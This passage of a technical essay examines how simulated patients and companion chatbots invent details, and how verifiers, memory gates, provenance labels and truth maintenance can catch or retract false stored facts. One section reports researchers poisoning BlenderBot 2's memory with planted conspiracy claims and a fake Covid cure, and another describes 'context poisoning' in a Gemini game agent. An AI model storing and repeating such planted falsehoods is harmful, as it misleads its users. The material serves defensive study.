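where r is its relevance to the question, c its strongest conflict with any known fact, and e its strongest entailment. With these weights, relevance can outweigh a contradiction. A perfectly relevant fact that certainly conflicts with the description (r = 1, c = 1, e = 0) scores 0.75, while a compatible but less relevant one (r = 0.6, c = 0, e = 0) scores 0.70. *Patient-Zero* avoids this by rejecting any answer its verifier finds contradictory, however well the answer fits the question.

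### How well current models detect contradictions

A general-purpose language model can now check for contradictions from instructions, without special training. In *VISTA*, Lewis, Perrault and colleagues (2025) gave several models 500 dialogues, half of which contained a reply that contradicted something the same speaker had said earlier. When OpenAI's GPT-5 read each dialogue as a whole, it detected 86.8% of the contradictions and wrongly reported a contradiction in about 8% of the dialogues that had none.

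GPT-5 detected only 15.2% of the contradictions when the program split each reply into atomic claims and compared these with claims saved from earlier turns. For example, one claim might place the assistant's brother in the city and another outside it. Both can be true if there are two brothers, and only the conversation makes clear that there is one. Adding the full dialogue to the prompt raised the detection rate to 86.4%.

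Splitting an answer into atomic facts makes it easier to decide what to store, but the verifier should still have access to the conversation the answer came from. A builder can also write the missing context into the stored fact, as in "his only brother lives in the city". Saved claims still help weaker models when the dialogue is in the prompt. DeepSeek-V3 detected 61.2% of contradictions with the saved claims and 33.6% without them, while the claims made little difference for GPT-5.

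A newer and smaller model did somewhat better on a different task. *ConflictScore* (2026) reports that GPT-5.4-mini detected 90% of the conflicts in sets of evidence and falsely reported a conflict in about 4% of the sets that had none. But the choice of model makes a large difference. In *The Logic Chain Breaking Point* (2026), five small open-weight models without special training in reasoning detected none of the contradictions in chains of logical statements, and one with 24 billion parameters detected 0.3%. They seem to have continued the chain without checking whether it made sense. A builder who runs a small model to save money should therefore test it on planted contradictions first.

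### Facts that conflict only together

Suppose a student asks Wunderlich how old he was when he became a father, and he answers "25". His profile says that he is 48 and that his elder son is 8. The answer is neutral towards each fact alone, since a man of 48 could have become a father at 25, and the father of an eight-year-old could have been 25 when the boy was born. But the two facts together rule it out, because a man of 48 whose eldest child is 8 became a father at 39 or 40.

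A verifier that compares the answer with one stored fact at a time, however accurate it is, will miss a contradiction that appears only when several facts are combined. Welleck and colleagues explicitly excluded such cases by assuming that every contradiction is between two sentences. Song and colleagues made the same assumption, as did Liu and colleagues. The labels in *Patient-Zero* also describe how an answer relates to one stored fact at a time.

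Checking every pair of facts in a record does not guarantee that the whole record is consistent either, as *Global Consistency Repair for Natural-Language Claim Sets* (2026) proves. The idea behind the proof can be put in terms of a family holiday. Suppose the memory store contains these three facts:

- Either Wunderlich or his wife went to Portugal, but not both.
- Either his wife or his brother went, but not both.
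- Either his brother or Wunderlich went, but not both.

Any two of these can be true together. But if the first two are true, Wunderlich and his brother either both went or both stayed home, which contradicts the third.

Checking facts in groups of three or four would not catch every contradiction. Suppose five relatives stay in a hotel with four rooms, and the store holds ten facts, one for each pair of relatives, that the two have different rooms. Any nine of these facts can be true together, because the remaining pair can share a room, but all ten can't. With more relatives and one room too few, even more facts must be checked together to find the contradiction.

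Gokul, Tenneti and Nakkiran (2025), in *Contradiction Detection in RAG Systems*, tested models on conflicts that appear only when three texts are combined. In one example, a family always spends its winter holidays in the tropics, goes skiing every winter, and takes only one holiday a year. The models read all the documents at once. Every model did better on conflicts between two documents than on those involving three. The best overall, Claude 3 Sonnet reasoning step by step, was right 95% of the time when it reported a conflict but detected only 57% of all the conflicts.

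These models date from 2024, and the test material is also doubtful. One printed example may not be a contradiction, since the family could ski near home without taking a holiday. In another, two of the documents that are supposed to exclude each other are identical. Human annotators saw a conflict in only 17 of the 40 three-document cases. Gokul and colleagues attribute this to the subtlety of the conflicts, but some of the other 23 cases may have contained none.

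Under a better definition, a new fact is inconsistent if any set of known facts refutes it. *Detecting Corpus-Level Knowledge Inconsistencies in Wikipedia with Large Language Models* (2025) uses such a definition for encyclopedia articles. For a patient, the simplest way to apply it is to put the whole profile into the verifier's prompt and ask whether the answer can be true of this person. The verifier then has both the patient's age and his son's, though it may still fail to connect them.

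The builder can also work out likely consequences beforehand and store them as separate facts. If the record includes "He became a father at 39 or 40", a simple comparison is enough to reject an invented age of 25. Ages, dates and daily amounts are good candidates because students often ask about them in a different form from the one in the profile.

### Numbers, dates and anatomy

One of the worst answers that Holderried and colleagues found conflicts with a single fact, that the patient, Wunderlich, drinks 4 to 5 litres a day. The chatbot said he drank about 10 to 12 litres a week instead of 28 to 35. The chatbot's figure is roughly a litre and a half a day, which is normal, so the answer removes a symptom that should make the student think of high blood sugar.

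A verifier can miss this because both numbers look reasonable until it converts one of them. *Accurate and Efficient Long-Term Memory for LLM Agents* (2026) describes a similar weakness in MOSAIC, a memory system that checks new facts for conflicts when it stores them. About 40% of the conflicts MOSAIC missed involved numbers that were wrong but plausible.

*Patient-Zero* describes its verifier as a check on meaning and character, and leaves arithmetic, time, anatomy and bodily limits to deterministic rules. These rules are tests in ordinary code that give the same result every time. The table applies some of the rules to things a patient might say.

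| What the rule requires | A statement that would break it |
|---|---|
| Body mass index must match height and weight. | A man who is 1.80 m tall and weighs 95 kg gives his index as 24. (It is about 29.) |
| Symptoms must begin before diagnosis, and diagnosis must come before treatment. | In mid-September, a man who has been losing weight for six weeks says he got tablets for it at Easter. |
| A disease of an organ requires that organ. | A woman whose ovaries were removed years ago reports an ovarian cyst last month. |
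| A description of anaemia must match the blood count. | A patient with very low haemoglobin says the test showed no anaemia. |

The rules accept an unhealthy laboratory value if it fits the patient's disease. For example, if the disease should raise blood sugar, the value has to fall within the range for that disease and its severity. A rule that accepted only healthy values would make every patient's results look normal.

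Such rules need structured information. To compare 10 to 12 litres a week with 4 to 5 litres a day, the program has to extract an amount, a unit and a period from each statement, convert them, and test whether the ranges overlap. It can't do this with "a few bottles", which gives no definite amount. It also has to identify which time the patient means, because "I used to drink about ten litres a week" may be true of the months before he fell ill.

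*Patient-Zero* does not explain how to convert a spoken answer into a form these rules can check. Its fixes for a broken rule, such as drawing a new age or rewriting the course of the illness, apply while the record is being written, before the conversation. To get the same protection during an interview, a builder would have to add a step that turns each answer into fields, probably using a language model. That step could still introduce errors, even though the calculation itself would be reliable.

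### Why "neutral" does not mean harmless

Even a perfect verifier or a complete set of rules would not reject Wunderlich's three weeks in a malaria region, because he could have taken such a trip, but the detail would lead a student to look for an infection.

The label "neutral" only describes how a new detail relates to the facts in the record, not how it affects what the student is trying to work out. This hardly matters in small talk, where no one is trying to make a diagnosis and a chatbot with a description of four or five sentences has to add neutral details to hold a conversation at all. Accepting neutral details is risky in a medical interview, because the most misleading additions are often compatible with the case.

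A builder can therefore also check whether an invented detail would change what the user should conclude or do. A favourite football team would not, but recent travel, a new medicine or a relative's illness might, as might the parrot that could explain Wunderlich's shortness of breath.

Some made-up numbers show how this works. Suppose the symptoms alone give a tropical infection a probability of 1%. Half of the patients with such an infection have recently been in a malaria region, compared with 1% of the others. If Wunderlich says that he has been to one, the probability becomes

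(0.01 × 0.5) / (0.01 × 0.5 + 0.99 × 0.01) ≈ 34%

and no sensible doctor would ignore it. If he says he hasn't, the probability falls to about 0.5%, which changes nothing the doctor would do. Both answers are inventions, and both are neutral towards the profile, but only the trip fails the test.

This suggests that an agent filling a gap should prefer the unremarkable answer, which is often but not always "no". When the disease in the case usually causes fever, denying an unrecorded fever would be misleading.

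The test should check whether an invented fact changes the actions needed as well as the most likely diagnosis. For example, an invented chest pain might leave diabetes as the most likely diagnosis but still require an urgent heart examination.

### Systems that limit inventions to minor details

Several builders try to restrict invention to minor details. Trewren and colleagues told their simulated surgical patients to add only details that did not change the core of the case, but one patient still made up insulin doses in a case about controlling blood sugar. Instructing the model that plays the patient is evidently not enough, because the model has to assess the importance of a detail while it is writing the answer.

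Mohammadi and colleagues' program PsyCPG, which turns psychiatric records into patient profiles, uses a separate model call to check for high-stakes content that the record does not support. The call also restricts how each fact may be used based on its origin, so details added to develop the patient's character may not be used as evidence about the diagnosis or the patient's safety.

The strictest limits apply to self-harm, harm to others, and abuse or vulnerability. If the record doesn't mention a current danger in one of these areas, the simulated patient must deny it when asked, while other missing details remain unknown. Mohammadi and colleagues present this rule as a way to control an experiment, and warn against interpreting a real patient's record like that. The exception seems sensible for a simulation, because an invented suicide plan would dominate the interview.

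PsyCPG also uses a simple rule to stop the patient from giving away the diagnosis by naming it. Ordinary software searches the patient's text for the diagnosis's name and code, including variant spellings in Persian. The search can't detect a description so typical of the disease that it reveals the diagnosis.

Sorting details into clinical and nonclinical ones is hard because a detail that looks minor by its topic can still affect the diagnosis. For example, the woman who fears serious illness used to be sociable, and PsyCPG labelled this detail as character development. But she now avoids social situations, so a psychiatrist could use the detail as evidence that her withdrawal is recent, which counts against lifelong social anxiety.

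A more direct version of the consequence test would compare two simulated doctors. One would receive the interview so far, and the other the same interview plus the new detail. If they would order different tests or rank the diagnoses differently, the program would reject the detail or save it for a teacher to review. Models vary from run to run, so the program would have to repeat the comparison or look for a large difference. Nobody appears to have tested this on invented details, and the comparison would miss details that matter only in combination, such as a parrot mentioned today and a cough mentioned next week.

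The program has to test an invented fact before the patient says it. If it only keeps the trip out of memory afterwards, later students won't hear about it, but the student who did is already thinking of malaria. The test also needs the correct diagnosis, which may be withheld from the model playing the patient, so it should return only a decision to accept or reject.

The same question is useful outside medicine. A game character can invent a childhood quarrel without changing what the player should do next, but if he invents a key hidden at the bottom of the well, the player will go and look for it.

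### Calls and waiting time

Checking a new claim against every pair of 50 known facts takes 1,225 comparisons, and checking it against every group of three takes 19,600. Gokul and colleagues therefore recommend giving the model all the documents at once, which needs only one call but relies on the model to find the conflicting combination.

A simulated patient that uses all the checks described so far might need five calls for each answer: one to write it, one to split it into claims, one to compare the claims with the record, and two for the simulated doctors. The last three can run at the same time. At one second per call, the student waits three seconds, or nine if the program rejects two answers before accepting a third. Many answers need fewer calls, because an answer that only repeats the profile adds no new detail whose consequences need testing.

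Lewis and colleagues report that their full procedure takes ten seconds to three minutes per dialogue, depending on the model. That is fast enough to evaluate finished conversations but could be too slow for a live one. PsyCPG needs five calls to prepare a profile, or seven if it has to revise the story, but no user is waiting while it does this.

### Conflicts the verifier never sees

Wunderlich's profile easily fits into one prompt, but a companion chatbot's memory may not after a year of daily conversations. The program then has to search for the facts that a new detail might contradict. If the search misses a fact that the detail does contradict, the verifier approves the detail.

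MOSAIC stores facts as a network and compares each new fact with those nearby. About 60% of the conflicts it missed involved facts too far away in the network for this search to reach. It detected conflicts that took several steps of reasoning more often than explicit ones, perhaps because the reasoning followed links in the network, while two directly contradictory statements could be in unconnected parts of it.

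Memory systems also differ widely in whether they keep the information that reveals a conflict. In *When Personal Memory Has No Single Answer* (2026), Letta returned every part of a conflict in 91.7% of cases, Mem0 in 69.1%, A-mem in 47.0% and MemOS in 46.2%. The conflicts in that test came from users' lives, not an agent's inventions, but a verifier faces the same difficulty with both. For a simulated patient, the safest solution is to include all the authored facts in every check and use search only to find relevant invented ones.

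### False alarms and evasive patients

A verifier can also do harm by rejecting good answers. Suppose 20 of a patient's next 1,000 answers contradict the record. At the rates Lewis and colleagues measured for GPT-5, the verifier would catch about 17 of them and reject about 78 good answers. Even at GPT-5.4-mini's lower false-alarm rate in *ConflictScore*, it would catch 18 bad answers and reject 37 good ones. In both cases, most rejections would be mistakes because good answers far outnumber bad ones.

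Answers that only look like contradictions are especially likely to cause false alarms. *TWIST* (2026), a test of conversational memory, includes such cases. With retrieved memories, GPT-4o correctly accepted 57% of these answers, compared with 74–84% for newer Claude and Gemini models. With the full context, GPT-4o's score fell to 37%, so giving a verifier more context can cause more false alarms.

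When the verifier wrongly rejects an answer, the patient usually gives another, and the student notices only a short delay. Repeating the same mistake every time causes a bigger problem. In one *Patient-Zero* case, the record ruled out previous heart failure and any known heart valve disease from birth. The patient reported an earlier narrowing of the aortic valve and denied heart failure. The verifier rejected this as a contradiction, although such a narrowing can develop later in life. If it rejects every version of that answer, the patient eventually says something like "I'm not sure" and seems evasive.

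Repeated rejection also favours vague answers such as "I had some heart trouble once", which make fewer claims that could conflict with anything. A builder can reduce this by letting the program accept, without further checks, answers that restate the authored facts, and by recording every rejected answer with the fact it supposedly contradicted. If the same fact keeps appearing in these records, the builder should check its wording before assuming that the patient's answers were wrong.

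## What happens when a stored invention is false, and can it be withdrawn?

Even a good verifier misses some contradictory answers. A program with write-back saves them along with the harmless inventions, and later retrieves them like any other fact. *Memory contamination* is the build-up of such false facts in a memory store, where later answers treat them as true. Zhang and Li (2026), in *ConsistencyGate*, measure it as

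ρ = (false facts in the store) / (all facts in the store)

Suppose the verifier fails to catch the invented detail that Wunderlich, who is allergic to penicillin, took amoxicillin, which is a penicillin. The known facts now include both the amoxicillin and the allergy, and the verifier checks every new answer against both. If a student asks which antibiotics he can take, "anything except penicillins" conflicts with the amoxicillin, and "amoxicillin was fine" conflicts with the allergy. A strict verifier rejects both answers until the agent runs out of attempts and the patient says he isn't sure. A lenient one may accept the second answer and save it, which leaves two entries that contradict the allergy.

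An invention can also become false after the program saves it. The trip to Portugal was acceptable as long as the profile didn't mention travel. If the teacher later adds that Wunderlich has not been abroad for five years, the trip contradicts the case, although the verifier made no mistake.

### A surname and a cup of tea

Landwehr and colleagues found a small example in their system for fictional characters, which turns a text into short memories before anyone talks to the character. One memory for Amina Osei, a new character they had created, included a surname for her partner that had no basis in the text.

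The surname does little harm, but it shows that a store can be contaminated before the first question. The surname would also be hard to detect as an error from the character's answers. Landwehr and colleagues had GPT-4 compare each claim in those answers with the retrieved memories and a short biography, and it rated 195 of Osei's 219 claims fully supported. An answer that repeated the surname would pass this test because it was in her memory.

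A false belief wasted far more time in a game that Google describes in its technical report *Gemini 2.5* (2025). Joel Zhang, an independent developer, had Gemini 2.5 Pro play *Pokémon Blue*. His program summarised the game every 100 turns, compressed the summaries every 1,000 turns, and kept a list of the agent's current goals. A thirsty guard in the game lets the player pass in exchange for a drink from a vending machine, but in later remakes he wants tea, an item that doesn't exist in the original. The agent set out to find the tea several times and spent many hours searching.

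In the worst cases, which Google calls "context poisoning," misinformation about the game gets into many parts of the context, such as the goals and the summary. Undoing it can take a very long time, presumably because correcting one part leaves the others unchanged. A second copy of Gemini read the same context every 25 turns to point out hallucinations, but some of the fixations came from this copy. For a second run, Zhang told the model to play as a newcomer and disregard what it knew about the game. This prevented several of the mistakes, though it may also have suppressed some useful knowledge.

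The agent was not free to invent the detail about the tea, because the game's designers had already decided what the guard wants. The agent could in principle have discovered this error, since the guard never let it through. A student who hears about Portugal gets no such feedback.

### How often memory systems save false details

*HaluMem* (Chen, Niu and colleagues, 2025) tested commercial and research memory systems on long conversations between an assistant and each of 20 fictitious users. The assistant sometimes mentions a false detail that resembles a true one, and the user neither confirms nor corrects it. In one example, the assistant says that the user's friends Linda and Mark were supportive. The user thanks it and talks about Linda and Joseph, but the memory system saves the detail about Mark.

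The researchers counted how many of these false details each system ignored and how many of the true details it saved. MemOS saved 74% of the true details but also 55% of the false ones. Memobase saved 19% of the false details and no more than 15% of the true ones. When the researchers added irrelevant material to the conversations, bringing them to about a million tokens per user, Mem0 ignored 88% of the false details but saved just 3% of the true ones. A system can therefore score well on ignoring false details because it saves very few details of any kind.

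Corrections often failed as well. When a user's circumstances changed, Mem0 updated the stored fact correctly in 25.5% of cases and MemOS in 62.1%, both on the shorter conversations. In nearly all the other cases, the system made no update rather than a wrong one. A user who corrects an agent's memory can't count on the stored fact changing.

HaluMem doesn't test whether a system detects a conflict before saving, so *Accurate and Efficient Long-Term Memory for LLM Agents* adds a test for this. *TRUSTMEM* (2026) instead examines every change to the store. Its own system left something out in 8.08% of changes, distorted a fact in 0.14% and added an unsupported one in 0.01%. These rates aren't directly comparable with HaluMem's much worse ones, because they are shares of all changes, whereas HaluMem counts how often a system accepts a false detail placed in front of it. *Learning to Remember*,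 a survey from October 2026, still lists the quality of what systems write to memory among the things future benchmarks should measure.

### A gate in front of the memory

Zhang and Li propose a check that every fact must pass before the program saves it. Given a candidate fact m and the context c it came from, the program asks a language model K times how strongly the context supports the fact. (K is a number of queries here, not the set of known facts.) Each reply is a score s between 0 and 1, and the program takes the average:

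p̂(m | c) = (s₁ + s₂ + … + s_K) / K

The program saves a fact only if its average score over K queries reaches a threshold τ. Zhang and Li recommend K = 5 and τ = 0.7. Scores of 1, 0.9, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4 average 0.68, so the program would not save that fact. Five queries take about a third of a second. The threshold matters more than the number of queries. On synthetic data, raising the threshold from 0.3 to 0.7 reduced contamination from 6.9% to 1.2% with the model Qwen2.5-32B, whereas going from one query to ten, with a threshold that varied, reduced it only from 6.9% to 5.6%.

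To measure contamination, the researchers needed facts that they knew to be false, so they planted them. They made three test sets, each with equal numbers of true and false facts:

- MemContam uses five short invented texts, including a biography, a recipe and a spacecraft's log. A language model extracted 1,000 true facts from them and produced 1,000 false variants by changing a number, negating a statement, replacing a name or adding a contradictory clause.
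- LoCoMo-Contam uses ten real long-term conversations, with 50 pairs of facts. The model changed exactly one detail in each true fact, so "Caroline moved from Sweden 4 years ago" became a move from Germany. It then rewrote both versions as remarks that one of the speakers might make.
- MSC-Contam does the same with 41 facts from 20 conversations in which each speaker had a short written persona.

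A program that saved everything would have a contamination rate of 50% on all three. The table shows the results with the gate and Qwen2.5-32B.

| Test set | Contamination with the gate | True facts saved |
|---|---|---|
| MemContam | 1.2% | 100% |
| LoCoMo-Contam | 34.1% | 58% |
| MSC-Contam | 36.7% | 93% |

The synthetic result is nearly perfect, but the test was easy because the texts are short and unambiguous and some of the false facts are crude. One, for example, replaces "MIT" with "Another". Zhang and Li regard 1.2% as an upper bound on what the gate can do.

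The percentages for the real conversations understate how many errors got through. They are consistent with the gate saving 15 of 50 planted errors and 29 of 50 true facts on LoCoMo-Contam, and 22 of 41 planted errors and 38 of 41 true facts on MSC-Contam. If those counts are right, the gate also refused 21 true facts on LoCoMo-Contam, many because the conversation only implied them or spread the evidence over several turns. For example, it gave a score of 0 to the true fact that Calvin went to a car show with his dad.

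Using a better model as the verifier helps. With Llama-3.3-70B, contamination on LoCoMo-Contam was 19.0%, and the verifier let through 68% of the true facts. Mistakes in the answer key may also account for a little of the error. *Ground Truth First* (2026) reports that an independent audit of the original LoCoMo questions found 6.4% of the answers wrong. At that rate, about three of the 50 "true" facts would be false.

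The experiment makes the gate look better than it would in use, because the researchers put the true facts directly into memory before presenting the planted remarks. When the gate checked the remark that Caroline came from Germany, memory already recorded that she came from Sweden. An agent meeting Caroline for the first time would have no such record, so the gate would have no evidence against Germany.

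Zhang and Li also argue that errors compound over a long conversation. In their 100-turn run on MemContam, a program that saved everything stayed at 50% contamination because the test supplied true and false facts in equal numbers. Its answers remained poor, with an F1 score of about 0.45, while the gated program reached 0.88. This shows false facts crowding out true ones during retrieval, but not one false fact leading to another, as might happen with the amoxicillin.

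### Supported by what?

The gate can stop an agent from saving details it was allowed to invent. Suppose Wunderlich has just told a student about his two weeks in Portugal, and the program uses the gate to decide whether to save the trip. If it compares the trip with his profile, it will find no support. Zhang and Li's prompt assigns 0.5 to a partly supported or ambiguous fact and 0 to one that is completely unsupported or contradicted, so the trip might score anything from 0 to 0.5. The gate rejects any score in that range, so Wunderlich may tell the next student that he stayed at home.

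If the program compares the trip with the transcript instead, the gate saves the trip because the patient's own words fully support it. But the gate would save the amoxicillin for the same reason.

| What Wunderlich says | Checked against the profile | Checked against the transcript |
|---|---|---|
| He is allergic to penicillin. | About 1, saved | About 1, saved |
| He spent two weeks in Portugal. | 0 to 0.5, refused | About 1, saved |
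| He took amoxicillin. | About 0, refused | About 1, saved |

The builder wants to save the trip and reject the amoxicillin, but neither column gives that result. The rule in *Patient-Zero*, which rejects only contradictions, can separate the two if the verifier identifies amoxicillin as a penicillin. Testing for support doesn't work here because the profile never supports an invention. The transcript is still useful for confirming that the patient said what the program is about to save.

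Checking against retrieved memory, as Zhang and Li did in the tests on real conversations, creates another problem. Once the trip is stored, it lends some support to a remark about the hotel in Portugal. If the trip is false, the gate will tend to admit facts that agree with it.

HaluMem treats a detail as false if only the assistant mentions it. This is right for facts about the user, such as who their friends are, because the assistant can't make them true by stating them. But the same rule would wrongly reject a companion's account of its own invented childhood, which has no other source. A program that stores both kinds of fact could therefore accept details about the user only if the user's words support them, and check what the agent says about its own character only for contradictions.

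### Falsehoods that a user plants

Users can also introduce false facts. Atkins and colleagues examined what might happen if somebody had brief access to another person's chatbot, or to one whose memory several people share. BlenderBot 2 tends to remember personal information, and they exploited this to make it save unrelated false claims, including conspiracy theories and a supposed cure for Covid-19. They succeeded with 114 of 150 messages.

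The researchers then added unrelated small talk and asked about the subject of each claim. When BlenderBot 2 relied only on its memory, 59.4% of its answers repeated the false claim, compared with 13.3% when nobody had planted it. When the chatbot could also search the internet, the figures were 50.8% and 20.3%, so searching reduced the effect but didn't remove it.

The chatbot using only memory brought up aliens in 84% of its answers to "What do we know about Area 51?", but when asked directly whether Area 51 contained aliens, it confirmed this in only 4%. A tester who checks a memory store by asking the agent to confirm suspected errors could therefore miss errors that an open question would reveal.

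BlenderBot 2 is old, and its successor blocked the claims used in this study, but the researchers got the successor to save less familiar falsehoods. Checking that a claim is supported by its source before storing it would not help much, because the user really did make the claim. *Eywa* (2026), which describes a memory system that checks facts against their sources, states that "provenance establishes source support, not external truth."

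### Recording where a fact came from

A false entry is much easier to remove if its origin is known, though the origin doesn't establish whether an entry is true. If every entry records which user supplied it, the builder can withdraw all of a malicious user's entries at once. The survey *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) recommends storing each memory with its type of source, the time, the agent that wrote it, the supporting evidence, any changes made to it and a level of confidence. Without this information, a later check can examine only the entry's wording.

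Psychologists study a similar ability in people under the name *source monitoring*. A person may remember a holiday clearly and still be unsure whether they went on it or only saw the photographs. *Mitigating Provenance-Role Collapse in Long-Term Agents via Typed Memory Representation* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a memory system called MEMIR that is designed around this idea. It stores exact passages from the conversation separately from the claims a model derives from them, and it accepts a claim as fact only if at least one passage supports it. If the retrieved claims don't answer a question, the model must say that the evidence is insufficient.

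On one benchmark of very long conversations, MEMIR scored 32.3 out of 100 for resolving contradictions, which is low but clearly better than the 20.6 scored by the best of five other systems. Requiring a supporting passage is not enough for an agent that invents details, because the agent's own answer about Portugal would count as one. The label also has to record who was speaking and whether they were reporting the profile or making something up.

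If each entry has an origin label (authored, user or invented), the program can rank entries by origin. When an authored fact conflicts with an invented one, the authored fact takes priority, and ordinary code can keep the invented one out of the prompt. Two conflicting inventions rank equally, so the builder might keep the one that more users have heard.

The program still has to detect the conflict, which the verifier failed to do when it accepted the amoxicillin. But it can check all the invented entries against the profile again overnight, using a stronger model and more time than an interview allows, and repeat the check whenever the teacher edits the case. A teacher who adds "no travel abroad for five years" would then get a list of the stored inventions that this line contradicts.

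A builder could also let inventions fade. In Landwehr and colleagues' system, a memory's strength after a time t without use is

R = e^(−dt/S)

where d sets how forgetful the character is and S how stable the memory is. They suggest a very high S for core memories from a trusted source and a lower one for memories of conversations. With d = 1 and S = 10 days, a memory that nobody has used for 30 days retains 5% of its strength. But each use multiplies S by a boost factor. If three students ask about travel first and the factor is 1.5, S rises to nearly 34 days, and the trip retains 41% of its strength 30 days after the last of them. Fading therefore removes the false details that nobody asks about and preserves the ones that mislead the most students.

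### Removing what rests on a retracted fact

Deleting the trip to Portugal may leave other entries that exist only because of it. Jon Doyle addressed this problem in 1979 with the *truth maintenance system*, a component that records why a reasoning program accepts each conclusion. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PACMI*, apply the method to agent memory. Each conclusion has one or more justifications, the facts it rests on. The system labels a conclusion "in" if at least one justification holds and "out" otherwise. When a fact goes out, the system relabels everything that depended on it.

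Suppose Wunderlich's memory contains three invented facts:

1. He spent the first two weeks of August in Portugal.
2. He was away from home in early August.
3. He missed a blood test on 10 August.

The second fact follows from the first. The patient invented the third, a missed blood test, when a student asked about tests, and he gave his absence as the reason. If the teacher then rules out the trip, a search for "Portugal" would find only the first fact, and the patient would still blame the missed test on an absence that never happened. A truth maintenance system follows the recorded justifications from the first fact to the second and then the third, and labels all three "out".

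If the teacher also writes that Wunderlich spent early August at his parents' house, the second fact has a new justification, so it stays in, and the third stays in with it.

| Fact | Rests on | Trip ruled out | Trip ruled out, parents' house added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two weeks in Portugal | The patient's answer | Out | Out |
| Away from home | Portugal, or the parents' house | Out | In |
| Missed blood test | Being away from home | Out | In |

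Labelling a fact "out" doesn't make its opposite true. *Do Language Models Rethink After Retraction?* (2026) cites a distinction from the formal theory of belief change between revising a belief and *contraction*, which removes a belief without asserting its negation. If the teacher withdraws the trip and adds nothing, Wunderlich's summer becomes a gap again, and the patient may invent another trip. A teacher who wants there to have been no trip has to write that into the profile, so that the verifier can reject any new one.

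### Writing the justifications down in time

A truth maintenance system needs to know which other facts each fact depends on, and in a conversation nobody records this. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Memories That Outlive Their Reasons*, observe that this information is easy to get when the program saves a fact and hard to reconstruct afterwards. The patient's answer explaining the missed blood test also says that he was away, but the teacher may not rule out the trip until weeks later.

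The Tether system records each fact together with its dependencies. Its tests used agents that publish software packages and similar objects. A package passes a security check only if everything it is built on also passes. In the simulated histories, the agent checks a package and remembers that it passed. Many conversations later, somebody mentions that a signing key several steps down the package's chain of dependencies has been revoked, but doesn't mention the package itself. Every stored record was true when the program wrote it, but the package is no longer safe.

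With an ordinary memory of separate facts, the agent published 62% of the packages and other objects whose failure lay further down the chain, compared with 0.3% with Tether. In such cases, Tether presents a stored "passed" as unsettled instead of changing it to "failed", and the agent checks again, which is contraction in practice. Discarding every stored result after any failure was equally safe but required 32% more checks than Tether.

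These results depend on the program recording the right dependencies. The model that wrote the memory captured 99.8% of them when the conversation stated them together with the check. When they came up in separate conversations, the agent published 9.4% to 22.1% of the failing objects. An agent that plays a character will probably do worse than the best case, since people rarely explain their lives as explicitly as a software build log lists components.

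*A State Change Is Local, Its Consequences Are Not* (2026) warns that wrong judgments about dependencies cause both missed and unnecessary revisions. It recommends that users be able to correct the links between memories as well as the memories themselves. *TRACE* (2026) tries to limit unnecessary revisions by using one model call to propose every stored statement that a new one might affect, and a second to decide whether each one conflicts with the new statement. For example, a conversation about trains doesn't invalidate an existing itinerary, but a change of destination can invalidate a recommendation tied to the old destination.

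In a test of PACMI, the full system made 3 errors in answering 300 questions, compared with 11 when it didn't trace dependencies, a difference too small to rule out chance. The questions involved short chains of three memories, and the researchers supplied the dependencies by hand. Tracing probably matters more when the chains are longer, but a builder with a short list of inventions could reasonably have a person review the list instead.

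### What current systems keep

*EvoMemState* (Xiang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes a memory for personal assistants that records where each fact came from and what has replaced it. Each entry contains a single statement with its source and time. If a newer fact updates an older one, the program links them with SUPERSEDES. If two facts conflict and nothing settles which is right, it links them with CONFLICTS_WITH. It never overwrites the original entries.

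When asked a question, the program finds the most similar facts and follows their links in both directions. A search that finds only the trip to Portugal would therefore also return the teacher's line about no travel abroad and the information that this line replaced the trip. Without these states and links, accuracy fell from 57.6% to 48.7% on a test of when and how to use memories, but hardly changed on ordinary questions about past conversations (45.5% and 45.2%).

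These two kinds of link would not lead from the trip to the missed blood test, because the trip neither replaces the test nor conflicts with it. PACMI has links for both purposes and also keeps replaced facts, but it has not yet had to work out the dependencies from raw conversation. Tether works them out, but only for the results of checks. A builder of simulated patients would have to combine the two approaches. If a program rewrites a single running summary, like the one Wang, Fu and colleagues built in 2023, the summary has no separate entries to label or link, so the builder would have to search it for every trace of the trip.

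The conversation also contains a copy of the invention. If the teacher withdraws the trip while a student is still talking to Wunderlich, the earlier answer remains in the prompt, and the model will keep generating replies consistent with it. The program has to remove that answer or add a correction after it.

### When users have already heard it

The program can erase the trip from its records but not from a student's memory. If a student returns for a second interview after the program has erased the trip and asks, "How was Portugal?", the patient may reply that he has never been there and never said so. The student will suspect that the patient is lying or losing his memory.

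Wang, Liu and colleagues point out that retracting a fact differs from deleting it, because a replaced fact is still the right answer to a question about the past. When PACMI detects that a question assumes an outdated fact, it puts both the old fact and the current one into the prompt. Wunderlich's model could then answer, "I know I told you Portugal, but that was wrong. I haven't been abroad for years."

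This answer is honest about the earlier conversation, but it sounds odd coming from a 48-year-old man talking about last summer. In medical training, the correction should probably come from outside the role-play, such as an on-screen note that the case has changed and the patient has not travelled. Correcting the travel history isn't enough for a student who has spent ten minutes on tropical infections, so the teacher should also ask whether the trip affected the student's diagnosis.

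A game character has more freedom. An innkeeper whose invented brother conflicts with the official story can admit that he made the brother up to get a free drink. The player's memory of the conversation stays correct, and the lie becomes part of his character. This works once or twice, but if every character in a village admits to lying, players will realize that the confessions are covering for the system's mistakes.

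A customer service agent that gives a false answer has to correct it plainly with the people who received it. Removing an invented refund rule from the store protects future customers but doesn't help someone who has already bought a ticket because of it, as Jake Moffatt did. The company can contact those customers only if the program has recorded which conversations used the rule. A builder should therefore mark the entry as withdrawn and keep it with that record instead of deleting it.
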